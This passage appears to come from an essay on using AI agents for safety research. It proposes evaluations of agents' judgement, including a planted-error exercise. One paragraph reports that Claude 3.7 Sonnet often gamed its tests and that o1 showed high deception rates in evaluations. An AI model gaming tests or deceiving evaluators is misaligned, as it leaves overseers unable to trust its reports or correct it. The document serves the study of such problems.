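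A cheaper experiment would take models that agents have already repaired, train them further on coding or machine learning tasks, and measure the ten failures again. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive such training. Leike gives some reason for concern, noting that early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved worryingly. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often gamed its tests, and OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations.

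Testing judgement requires questions that are hard to assess but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from a research project that finished after the model's training data ends, and comparing how well agents and people continue it. They also propose testing whether agents can forecast events that tend to occur together, which requires the same skill as combining related safety studies. Developers could give these tests to two copies of a model, one also trained on scored safety tasks. If that copy did better, training on scored tasks would be improving judgement as well.

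They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of safety research while a second team uses agents to look for them. This would test directly whether people can catch a flawed safety argument with AI help. However, planted errors may differ from those agents make by accident, some of which Bowkis and colleagues expect to be unlike human mistakes.
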